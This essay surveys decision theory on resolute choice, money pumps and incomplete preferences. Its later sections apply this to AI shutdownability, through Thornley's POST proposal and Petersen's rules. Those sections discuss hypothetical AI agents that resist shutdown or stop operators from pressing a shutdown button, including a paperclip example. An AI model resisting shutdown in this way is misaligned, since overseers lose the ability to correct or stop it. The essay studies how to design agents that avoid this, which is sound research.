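A case in Rabinowicz (1995), *Om Seidenfelds kritik av sofistikerade brott mot oberoendeaxiomet*, shows how badly an agent without self-control can fare. The paper is in Swedish and concerns the philosopher Teddy Seidenfeld's criticism of sophisticated choice. In terms of the Allais tree, suppose that at 8.55 the agent can pay a small fee to have X replaced by nothing. A sophisticated agent pays, because it will then take Y if the ball is white. If the ball is orange, the agent has wasted the fee. If the ball is white, it must choose between Y and nothing, both less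 the fee, when it could have chosen between X and Y. So whichever ball it draws, it will wish at that moment that it had not paid. Rabinowicz finds this awkward but thinks an agent might live with it, because the regret need not last. If Y pays out, the agent has nearly $5 million, whereas it would have taken the $1 million if it had kept the option of X.

The sophisticated agent can argue that a dominating plan is relevant only if the agent can carry it out, and that it cannot carry out the free plan to take Y. Gauthier would reply that only the agent's own view of what it has reason to do prevents it from carrying out that plan. Rabinowicz's position is stronger where the obstacle is an ordinary limit on willpower, which an agent may have to plan around whatever it believes about reasons.

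### Gustafsson's objections

In *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), Gustafsson argues that no way of being resolute saves an agent that violates expected utility. The first way he considers is to keep to the plan while still preferring to drop it. Gustafsson objects that this is irrational, because an agent's preferences already reflect everything it cares about if we describe its options fully.

The best reply, in Thoma's *Instrumental Rationality Without Separability* (2018), depends on what we count as the agent's ends. Suppose the agent values prospects in their own right. Then at 9.05 one of its ends is to get the prospect it most prefers, which is X, and taking Y defeats that end. But if prospects can be ends, it is hard to criticise anyone for choosing a dominated one. Thoma imagines flipping a coin to decide which of two friends gets some candy, when more can be added for free, but only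 if the friend on the left wins. A person who cares enough about giving both friends an equal chance will refuse the extra candy, even though adding it could not have made either friend worse off. In the same way, an agent that cares about prospects for their own sake may not be open to criticism when it pays $10,000 to be bound to Y.

If instead only outcomes are ends, paying the $10,000 is a clear mistake, because it leaves the agent with less money however the chance events turn out. But the agent's preference for X over Y at 9.05 is then only a view about which gamble is the better means to money, and taking Y does not defeat any of its ends. So critics who call both the sophisticated agent and the resolute agent irrational need a different standard for each.

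I think this answers the objection for agents that violate independence, but much less well for agents with cyclic preferences. At the last step of the upfront money pump, such an agent chooses between A and C, which involve no risk, and it prefers C. If it keeps A while still preferring C, it acts against a preference between outcomes, which is irrational on either standard.

On another reading, which follows McClennen's book, the agent revises its preferences when it adopts the plan. Gustafsson replies that if an agent must replace its preferences to escape a money pump, the argument against the original preferences has succeeded. This reply assumes that the revised preferences replace the original ones, which McClennen can deny. The Allais agent still prefers the 10% chance of $5 million to the 11% chance of $1 million, which is why it adopted the plan, and it would still take the sure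 million in a tree that began at 9.05. It has given up only separability, the idea that its preference in that simpler tree must decide what it does in this one.

Gustafsson also argues that adopting a plan in a way that changes one's preferences is an extra option, which the original tree does not contain. If we add that option, we can attach a price to it. An agent that finds the price too high will not buy the change, and is back in the original money pump. A defender can answer that the price changes the problem, because A is no longer free if the agent can keep it only by paying to revise its preferences. Gustafsson would insist that the agent could still refuse every offer without revising anything, and that only its preferences prevent it from doing so. Gauthier and the defenders of sophisticated choice disagreed about the same question, whether such an agent can have A for free.

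The objection about extra options is stronger against the reading on which adopting a plan removes the ability to deviate, because an agent that can disable its own later choices has an option that the money pump's decision tree leaves out. Gustafsson also points out that people who have made plans still seem able to drop them, even if they never do. I don't see a good way to defend this reading, but resolute choice doesn't need it. Wise choice requires only that the agent *will* keep to the plan, and one can be confident of that without losing the ability to deviate.

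Perhaps the agent has a second-order preference for being steadfast, which outweighs its ordinary preference for X. Gustafsson objects to this reading on the premise that expected utility theory applies to an agent's overall preferences. If the agent cares about steadfastness, that concern belongs among its overall preferences, and calling it second-order adds nothing. The natural reply is to accept this and include the concern in the description of the outcomes. The agent then chooses at 9.05 between taking Y as planned and taking X in breach of the plan.

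### Does caring about the plan honour sunk costs?

If an outcome can include whether the agent kept its plan, almost any behaviour can be made to fit almost any axiom. Gustafsson therefore counts two outcomes as different only if it is rational to care about the difference, and he argues that it is not rational to care about whether one kept a plan. Having decided to do something is not in itself a reason to do it. Nor is it rational to care about whether one has been money pumped. If the agent could once have had A for free and no longer can, that lost opportunity is a sunk cost, which a rational agent ignores.

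This objection works well against an agent that refuses to trade only because it hates having been exploited. Suppose an agent that started with A has traded its way to B and can now pay for A⁻, which it prefers to B. Refusing because it could once have had A for free would be like sitting through a dull film because the ticket was expensive.

In the upfront money pump, an agent that keeps its plan to refuse all three offers never loses anything, so it has no earlier loss to make good. Gustafsson anticipates this kind of reply and argues that after the first offer the agent can no longer be money pumped, so a dislike of being pumped gives it no reason to refuse the later trades. It will therefore take B at the second step, and should foresee at the start that it cannot end up with A. But this argument works only against an agent that refuses in order to avoid being pumped. If the agent also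 cares about keeping its plan, it still has a reason to refuse at the second and third steps, unless Gustafsson is right that a past decision gives no reason by itself.

The argument therefore depends mostly on that premise, and a defender of resolute choice need not say that the bare decision is what matters. Gauthier holds that an agent has reason to keep to a plan because doing so is part of the best course of action it could choose. According to *McClennen on Resolute Choice*, McClennen even allowed that an agent that never made a plan might consider what it would have resolved to do if it had thought about the matter earlier. On that view, the agent need not be loyal to any past event.

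Agents that violate independence have a further reply. Machina held that a risk someone has taken remains relevant even if it doesn't materialise. In a passage that Thoma quotes, he describes such a risk as "gone in the sense of having been consumed". His best-known example is a mother with one treat and two children. She doesn't mind which child gets it, but she would rather toss a coin than pick one. Once the first child wins the toss, she wants that child to have the treat and sees no need to toss again. What could have happened still matters to her, but nobody would accuse her of honouring a sunk cost.

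The usual answer is that she cares about fairness, so a treat given after a fair toss is a different outcome from a treat given without one. That seems right, but defending the Allais agent in the same way creates a difficulty. Including risks already borne in the outcomes, like including disappointment, may mean that the Allais preferences no longer violate independence. So this reading can make the agent rational, but perhaps only by removing the violation that resolute choice was supposed to make safe.

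(Gustafsson's book also discusses a weaker kind of resolution, in which the agent keeps to its plan only when it does not prefer to drop it. That version matters mainly for incomplete preferences.)

### What a resolute agent must take into account

Even if resolute choice is rational, it may not help people who are averse to risk. *Risk Aversion and the Long Run*, also by Thoma, starts from the economist Paul Samuelson's story of a colleague who turned down an even chance of winning $200 or losing $100, but said he would accept a hundred such bets. The hundred bets have an expected gain of $5,000 and less than a 0.5% chance of an overall loss. Many people would sympathise with both answers, but expected utility theory cannot easily accommodate both if the colleague would reject the single bet at any level of wealth he might reach during the hundred bets.

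Lara Buchak's risk-weighted expected utility theory can. It starts with the worst outcome and adds each possible improvement, weighted by a function of the probability of doing at least that well. If the function squares the probability and utility is linear in money, the single bet is worth

−100 + (0.5)² × 300 = −25

so the colleague rejects it. Two bets together are worth −12.50, but three are worth

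−300 + 300 × [(7/8)² + (1/2)² + (1/8)²] = 9.375

and a hundred are worth about $4,005. The possible losses come to matter less as the bets offset one another.

Suppose the colleague gets one bet a day for a hundred days and learns the results only at the end. A sophisticated colleague rejects every bet, and would pay up to about $4,005 to be bound to accept them all, while a resolute one accepts them all without paying. This is McClennen's argument again. But people face small risks all the time, such as when they choose between a slow, reliable route to work and a faster one that may be late, or between a dull restaurant and one of uneven quality. A resolute agent plans for all the choices it expects to face, so these future gambles are all relevant to its current choice. As the number of similar, independent gambles grows, the average value of each approaches its ordinary expected utility.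 Over a lifetime of small gambles, a resolute agent that follows Buchak's theory will therefore choose almost exactly as expected utility theory recommends, and its aversion to small risks will hardly ever show in its choices.

If defenders of Buchak's theory let the agent plan over whatever period it likes, or be less than fully resolute, the same attitude to risk would be compatible with taking all the bets, some of them, or none. Thoma argues that the theory would then give little guidance and would no longer describe a stable trait such as prudence.

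This is a serious problem for using resolute choice to defend everyday caution, but it does not apply to every violation of expected utility. Thoma's conclusion concerns small stakes, and few people expect enough chances at a million dollars for the risks to average out. The Allais agent may therefore keep its preferences and be resolute about them, provided it reserves them for choices that are large compared with the rest of its life.

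### Resolute choice as a case against independence

*On The Independence Axiom*, a recent forum essay, uses McClennen's idea to argue that rational agents can do without independence. It compares the axiom with Euclid's parallel postulate, which mathematicians tried for centuries to derive from his other postulates before finding that geometry could be consistent without it. Since Hammond's theorem assumes separability, an agent that rejects separability can violate independence and still follow its plans. The essay concludes that such an agent is safe from money pumps.

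The reasoning is sound for the resolute agent. But the essay also claims that dynamic consistency is enough to prevent exploitation, so sophisticated choosers are immune to money pumps too. The $10,000 binding offer is a counterexample, because the sophisticated agent follows its plan exactly and still pays for something it could have had for free. The essay also quickly dismisses the question of whether keeping to a plan is rational. It likens resolute choice to honouring any commitment that has become burdensome, without saying whether the agent's preferences change or the agent acts against them.

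Its main example does not settle the matter either. The essay presents ergodicity economics, an approach associated with the physicist Ole Peters, as a form of resolute choice. The agent maximises the long-run growth rate of its wealth, which means maximising the expected logarithm of wealth when gains and losses multiply its wealth, and expected wealth when they add to it. The essay counts this change of utility function between environments as a violation of independence. But within either environment the agent maximises the expectation of a fixed function, and so satisfies independence. It would make the same choice at 9.05 as it planned at 8.55, without needing any resolve.

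## Agents with incomplete preferences: Petersen, Thornley and their critics

A resolute agent with cyclic preferences can escape the upfront money pump only by refusing something it prefers. Resolute choice is less demanding for an agent with incomplete preferences, because such an agent can keep to a sensible plan without acting against any of its preferences.

An agent can lack a preference between two options either because it is indifferent or because its preferences have a gap. In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (2025), the philosopher Elliott Thornley distinguishes the two by what happens when one option is improved. An indifferent agent will prefer the improved option, however small the improvement, while an agent with a gap will still lack a preference after some improvements. Elsewhere, Thornley gives the example of choosing between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding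 album. Someone who can't decide between them may still be undecided when the egg comes with an extra dollar.

### A pump that permits a loss

Let A be the egg, B the album, and A⁻ the egg minus a dollar. The agent prefers A to A⁻ but has no preference between B and either of them. It starts with A, may swap it for B, and may then swap B for A⁻. Neither swap goes against its preferences, but an agent that makes both has paid a dollar to end up with the egg it started with.

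The agent's preferences permit this loss but don't require it. They equally permit the agent to keep the egg, or to take the album and stop there. In the upfront money pump, by contrast, an agent with foresight and cyclic preferences has to take the losing option.

The agent can avoid the loss by deciding at the outset that if it gives up A for B, it will keep B. When it is then offered A⁻ for B, it has no preference between the two, so it can follow the plan without acting against its preferences. Thornley makes this the main difference from the cyclic case, where the agent has to act against a strict preference to follow the plan.

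The agent still gives up separability. It would find both B and A⁻ acceptable if the choice between them stood alone, but once it has passed up A, it finds only B acceptable. But it doesn't need to revise its preferences or resist temptation, so most objections to resolute choice don't apply to it.

### Coherence arguments and Thornley's rule

This small pump is important to a dispute in AI safety. Writers in the field have often argued that an agent will pursue dominated strategies unless it can be represented as maximising expected utility. They then argue that advanced AI agents will not pursue dominated strategies, so they will behave like expected utility maximisers. Many of these writers add that such agents are likely to seek resources and resist shutdown. These are known as coherence arguments, and their proponents often attribute the first step to "coherence theorems".

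In 2023 Thornley denied that any theorem establishes that step. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that an agent can be represented as maximising expected utility if and only if its preferences satisfy the four axioms, but their theorem is not about dominated strategies. Dutch book arguments concern sure losses, but they constrain degrees of belief rather than preferences. The complete class theorem, a result from statistics, connects undominated policies with maximising expected utility, but it already assumes that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive.

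One critic replied that Thornley's definition of a coherence theorem was oddly narrow, since all theorems have assumptions and it is easy to prove that an agent willing to pay its way round a cycle will lose money. This complaint about terminology is reasonable, but the critic agreed that completeness needs a separate defence. So anyone arguing from "avoids dominated strategies" to "maximises expected utility" needs a money pump for completeness. Gustafsson's pumps for the other axioms need one too, since they assume that the agent's preferences are complete.

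Thornley proposes that agents avoid the money pump by never choosing an option worse than one they have already turned down. An agent that follows this rule may swap the egg for the album, but will not then swap the album for the egg minus a dollar.

Thornley shows that even in more complicated trees the rule will not force the agent to act against its preferences, provided the agent's strict preferences are transitive, it knows which offers are coming, and it can predict its own later choices. Suppose the agent turns down A and later has to choose between P and Q. It prefers P to Q, but the rule excludes P because P is worse than A. By transitivity, Q is also worse than A. Everything the agent could get by turning down A was therefore worse than A, so an agent with foresight would have kept A.

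The rule does not cover cases where the agent does worse by refusing to trade. Suppose it can swap A for B and then B for A⁺, an improved version of A. If it keeps A, it misses out on A⁺, but it has not previously turned down anything better than A. Thornley therefore proposes a broader rule. The agent considers all the available sequences of trades, excludes any that lead to a worse outcome than another sequence would, and picks freely among the rest. In effect, it chooses a plan at the outset and sticks to it, so this is McClennen's resolute choice with a partial ranking in place of a complete one.

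### Why it matters for shutdown

Thornley's interest in incomplete preferences comes from the problem of designing AI agents that do not resist shutdown. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) sets out the conditions behind one of his earlier theorems, including transitive preferences and choice by backward induction, the method of the sophisticated chooser. Under these conditions, an agent that can influence its shutdown button acts on its preferences between the resulting prospects. Many agents would favour preventing shutdown because they would expect to achieve more if they kept running.

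*Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, which Thornley last revised in July 2026, proposes training agents that have no preference about when they are shut down. POST stands for "preferences only between same-length trajectories". A trajectory is one way the agent's career could go, and its length is the number of time steps before shutdown. A money-making agent of this kind prefers earning $3 in one step to earning $2 in one step, but has no preference between either of these and earning $5 in two steps. These three trajectories have the same structure as A, A⁻ and B, so the agent's preferences are incomplete.

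In practice, an agent can rarely fix the time of its shutdown. Its actions only make some times more or less likely. Thornley argues that a competent agent will not accept a loss to shift probability between outcomes when it has no preference between them. He compares the agent to a customer in an ice cream shop who gets a flavour by spinning a wheel. If the customer has no preference between any of the flavours, they have no reason to bribe the seller to bias the spin.

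Suppose an agent cares only about making paperclips. If it allows shutdown, it has a 90% chance of being shut down early with one paperclip and a 10% chance of being shut down later with three. If it resists, it has a 10% chance of being shut down early with none and a 90% chance of being shut down later with two. Allowing shutdown yields 1.2 paperclips on average and resisting yields 1.8, so an agent that maximised the expected number would resist. Thornley's agent compares the options separately for each shutdown time. It prefers one paperclip to none if shut down early, and three to two if shut down later, so it allows shutdown. The argument depends on resistance leaving the agent worse off at each shutdown time, as it does here, and Thornley states this condition explicitly.

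The proposal would be unlikely to work if competent agents had to have complete preferences, because making an agent more capable would tend to remove the gaps in its preferences that keep it from resisting shutdown. The money pump with the egg and the album is therefore a direct challenge to the proposal.

### Gustafsson's objection

Gustafsson does not deny that an agent could avoid the loss by keeping to a plan, but he objects in *Money-Pump Arguments* that it is not irrational to drop a plan when one has no preference for keeping it. He thinks a past decision gives no reason by itself, so taking A⁻ at the second offer is as rational as keeping B. An agent with incomplete preferences could then still move from A to A⁻ by steps that are each rational, and Gustafsson takes this to show that the preferences are at fault.

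He also adds a principle of caution to try to show that the loss is compelled, not just permitted. Roughly, the principle is that an agent should avoid reaching a later choice at which it might rationally make itself worse off, if reaching that choice could not make it better off. A resolute agent does not need this caution. It knows that it will keep B, so it has no reason to pay to avoid the second offer. The principle is plausible only for an agent that regards its own later choice as outside its control.

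A defender of incomplete preferences can also say that rationality applies to a series of choices as well as to each choice in it. Taking A⁻ instead of B is fine in isolation, but taking it after giving up A is part of a plan the agent had reason to reject from the start. Gustafsson would reply that this denies separability. It does, but only modestly, because the agent considers what it passed up only to settle a choice that its preferences leave open.

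Thornley avoids the question of whether resolute choice is rational. For his purposes, it need only be possible and something we can train agents to do. Gustafsson's premise implies that a rational agent might take A⁻, but this does not threaten Thornley's position. An agent with no preference between B and A⁻ is also rationally permitted to keep B, and to do so reliably. A designer wants to know what a trained agent will do, and can penalise it in training whenever it throws money away. Whether this training would generalise to unfamiliar decisions is an empirical question.

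Gustafsson returns to the subject in a later paper, *A Behavioural Money-Pump Argument for Completeness*. Behaviour raises a difficulty for Thornley, who counts an agent as preferring X to Y if it reliably chooses X, and as lacking a preference if it sometimes chooses one and sometimes the other. A resolute agent that has given up A reliably keeps B when offered A⁻. Taken at face value, this behaviour would show that the agent prefers B to A⁻, rather than lacking a preference between them. To avoid this conclusion, we have to identify the agent's preferences from choices that stand alone, and treat its choices within a plan separately.

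### Petersen's rule

Thornley's rules are informal. Petersen's *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023) gives a precise version of them and proves when it works. An agent is unexploitable if its preferences never compel it to accept a sure loss. It is opportunistic if it never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain, even when its preferences permit it to. The pump with the egg threatens only opportunism.

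Petersen starts from a rule for single choices that the philosopher Richard Bradley proposed. Bradley (2015) argues that rational preferences need not be complete or transitive, as long as they satisfy a weaker condition called Suzumura consistency, which forbids any cycle in which each option is at least as good as the next and at least one is strictly better. Bradley's rule, Strong Maximality, first eliminates every option to which the agent prefers another. It then eliminates any option that the agent regards as equal to an eliminated one. Suppose an agent prefers A to D and is indifferent between D and E, but has no preference between A and E. Strong Maximality eliminates D because the agent prefers A, and then eliminates E because the agent regards it as equal to D. A rule that excluded only options worse than some alternative would permit E.

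Under Petersen's own rule, Dynamic Strong Maximality, the agent starts at each point with the plans that Strong Maximality permits given what it can still reach. It then excludes any plan that was strictly worse than another plan available earlier. At the second offer in the pump, Strong Maximality permits both B and A⁻, but the agent excludes A⁻ because it could have had A. This second step only narrows down options that the agent already finds acceptable, so the rule never requires it to choose against its preferences.

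An agent's protection against money pumps depends on how it approaches the decision tree. Petersen, like Gustafsson, distinguishes myopic agents from naive ones. Petersen's myopic agent does not look ahead. If its preferences are Suzumura consistent and it applies Strong Maximality at each step, no series of offers without chance events can force it into a loss, but it may still trade A for B and then B for A⁻.

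The naive agent plans ahead but keeps reconsidering, like the chooser who paid the ticket trader twice. If it uses Petersen's dynamic rule, any plan it finds acceptable at the start stays acceptable, and any continuation it later finds acceptable belongs to a plan it would have accepted at the start. It therefore never ends up with something worse than it could have had. Petersen extends this result to trees with chance events, provided the probability of an event does not depend on what the agent plans to do after it.

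Sophisticated choice is harder to define for these agents, since backward induction fails when the agent cannot predict which of several acceptable options it will take. Petersen borrows a remedy from Rabinowicz, in which the agent splits the problem into versions, one for each option it might take at the later point, solves each version, and picks the solution it likes best. The dynamic rule makes this agent opportunistic, even when a predictor has already responded to what the agent will do later. Strong Maximality alone does not, because backward induction compares only the options at one point at a time.

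Petersen considers the result too obvious to need a formal proof for resolute agents, since they never carry out a plan that was worse than another from an earlier point of view.

Petersen's naive agent can do as well as a resolute one, unlike the myopic Allais agent, for two reasons. First, Petersen's results under uncertainty assume preferences that can be represented by a set of rankings, each of which evaluates gambles by their expected value. The agent prefers one option to another only when it is higher in every ranking. Such an agent violates completeness but not independence, so the results do not cover agents with Allais preferences or anyone else who violates independence. Second, the naive agent's choice at the second offer depends on an option it can no longer reach, so it gives up separability just as a resolute agent does. It follows a rule about which options are acceptable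 instead of a plan like that of McClennen's agent, but Gustafsson could ask the same question about the rule as he does about the plan, namely why A should still matter once it is no longer available.

A later version of this work, *Dynamic choice without the completeness axiom*, is forthcoming in *Theory and Decision*. In it, Petersen assumes that preferences are transitive and looks for the most permissive rule an agent with incomplete preferences can follow. Petersen's motivation is that two popular views can conflict, even in everyday decisions where nobody's preferences change. The game theorist Robert Aumann held that completeness is neither an accurate description of people nor a convincing requirement on them, while most decision theorists think that a rational agent must be dynamically consistent.

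### Does the agent end up acting as if its preferences were complete?

John Wentworth and David Lorell, who write about AI alignment, have argued that agents with incomplete preferences tend to complete them. In their example, an agent has a mushroom pizza and prefers pepperoni to mushroom, but has no preference between anchovy and either of them. It refuses to swap mushroom for anchovy, and so misses a later chance to swap anchovy for pepperoni. If it committed in advance to accepting such swaps, it would sometimes get pepperoni instead of mushroom and never the reverse. This commitment amounts to filling in the missing preferences.

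Thornley replied that an agent that plans over whole sequences of trades will make both swaps anyway. Wentworth objected that real agents do not know which trades they will be offered. Thornley answered that the agent can treat the uncertain offer as part of a gamble. Suppose there is a 50% chance of a pepperoni offer, which the agent would accept with probability p. If it takes the anchovy, it has a probability of 0.5p of ending up with pepperoni, and otherwise it keeps the anchovy. It can compare that gamble with the mushroom pizza like any other two options. If the agent does not know that a pepperoni offer might come, it may miss out on the pepperoni, but a possibility it is unaware of gives it no reason to change its preferences.

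This answers the claim that the agent itself will want complete preferences. It is less reassuring about training, as Thornley acknowledged. A designer or a training process can favour complete preferences because of losses the agent never notices.

Wentworth makes a different objection to Petersen, which is that an agent following the dynamic rule picks one of several acceptable plans at the start and from then on behaves as though it had complete preferences favouring that plan. Petersen had anticipated a similar objection and gave the example of a mule that cannot compare a bale of hay with a bucket of water. Once the mule sets off towards the hay, we can predict where it will end up, but the water was also an acceptable choice. Petersen holds that what matters is which plans were permissible at the outset, and that we cannot learn this from one observed path.

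Wentworth argues that this only moves the problem to the agent's initial choice of plan. Suppose the agent has no preference between its shutdown button being pressed and not being pressed. It might adopt a plan on which the button is not pressed, and then actively stop its operators from pressing it. It could equally have adopted the opposite plan, but that would be little comfort.

The objection is a good one against any proposal that relies on gaps alone. But the paperclip example suggests an answer, because stopping the operators usually means giving something up. An agent that won't give anything up to change the probability of early shutdown prefers not to follow the plan Wentworth describes, so it would not adopt it. The gap explains why the agent won't make the sacrifice, and the further condition about such sacrifices turns this into a reliable tendency to allow shutdown. Wentworth's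 scenario remains a worry where resistance requires no sacrifice or where training has failed to instil that condition.

Petersen also considers agents that discover new options as they go. Suppose an agent swaps A for B, expecting no further offers, and is then offered A⁻. To avoid ending up with less than it could have had, it must keep B, so the unexpected offer settles a choice that its preferences left open. But Petersen proves a limit to this for trees without chance events. If the options fall into separate classes, and the agent can compare any two options within a class but none across classes, its choice always remains open between at least as many options as there are classes. With two classes, for example, the choice between the best option in each stays open however many unexpected offers the agent receives.

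Thornley and his critics also dispute whether an observer could tell agents with incomplete preferences from agents with complete ones. One critic argued that, for any single sequence of actions, we can find a utility function that would have produced it. Thornley gave the counterexample of an agent that swaps A for B, swaps B back for A, and then refuses to swap A for B⁺, an improved version of B. The critic replied that an agent with complete preferences might do the same if A were its favourite outcome, since it need not take the shortest route to A. That seems right about a single sequence.

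Agents with incomplete preferences can still behave differently from agents with complete preferences across many choices. Suppose an agent prefers B⁺ to B but will not pay to shift probability between A and B in either direction, nor between A and B⁺. If its preferences were complete, it would be indifferent in both cases, and therefore also indifferent between B and B⁺. But it prefers B⁺, so its preferences are incomplete. Petersen made a similar point about prediction. An agent that picks either A⁺ or B from a menu of A⁺, A and B looks indifferent between A⁺ and B. If it were, it would always pick B⁺ from a menu of A⁺, B and B⁺, whereas an agent with a preferential gap between A⁺ and B might still pick A⁺.

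The critic still asked why we should not build the agent with complete preferences, if such an agent could have produced any behaviour we see. But an agent with complete preferences that matches one run may not match the next, and Thornley's proposal depends on what an agent would do across a range of choices about shutdown. Anthony DiGiovanni draws a related distinction in a forum discussion titled *Consequentialist Foundations for Expected Utility* (2026). Showing that we can represent an agent's behaviour as satisfying completeness does not settle whether the agent should have complete preferences when it compares its options.

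Thornley has conceded a harder problem for agents with incomplete preferences. Even if resolute choice protects them from every money pump, they may have no objection to their preferences becoming complete. Agents usually have a reason to protect their preferences from change, because they expect a changed version of themselves to make choices they now consider worse. An agent with no preference between A and B has no such reason to avoid coming to prefer A. It would then choose A, and its present preferences do not count against that.
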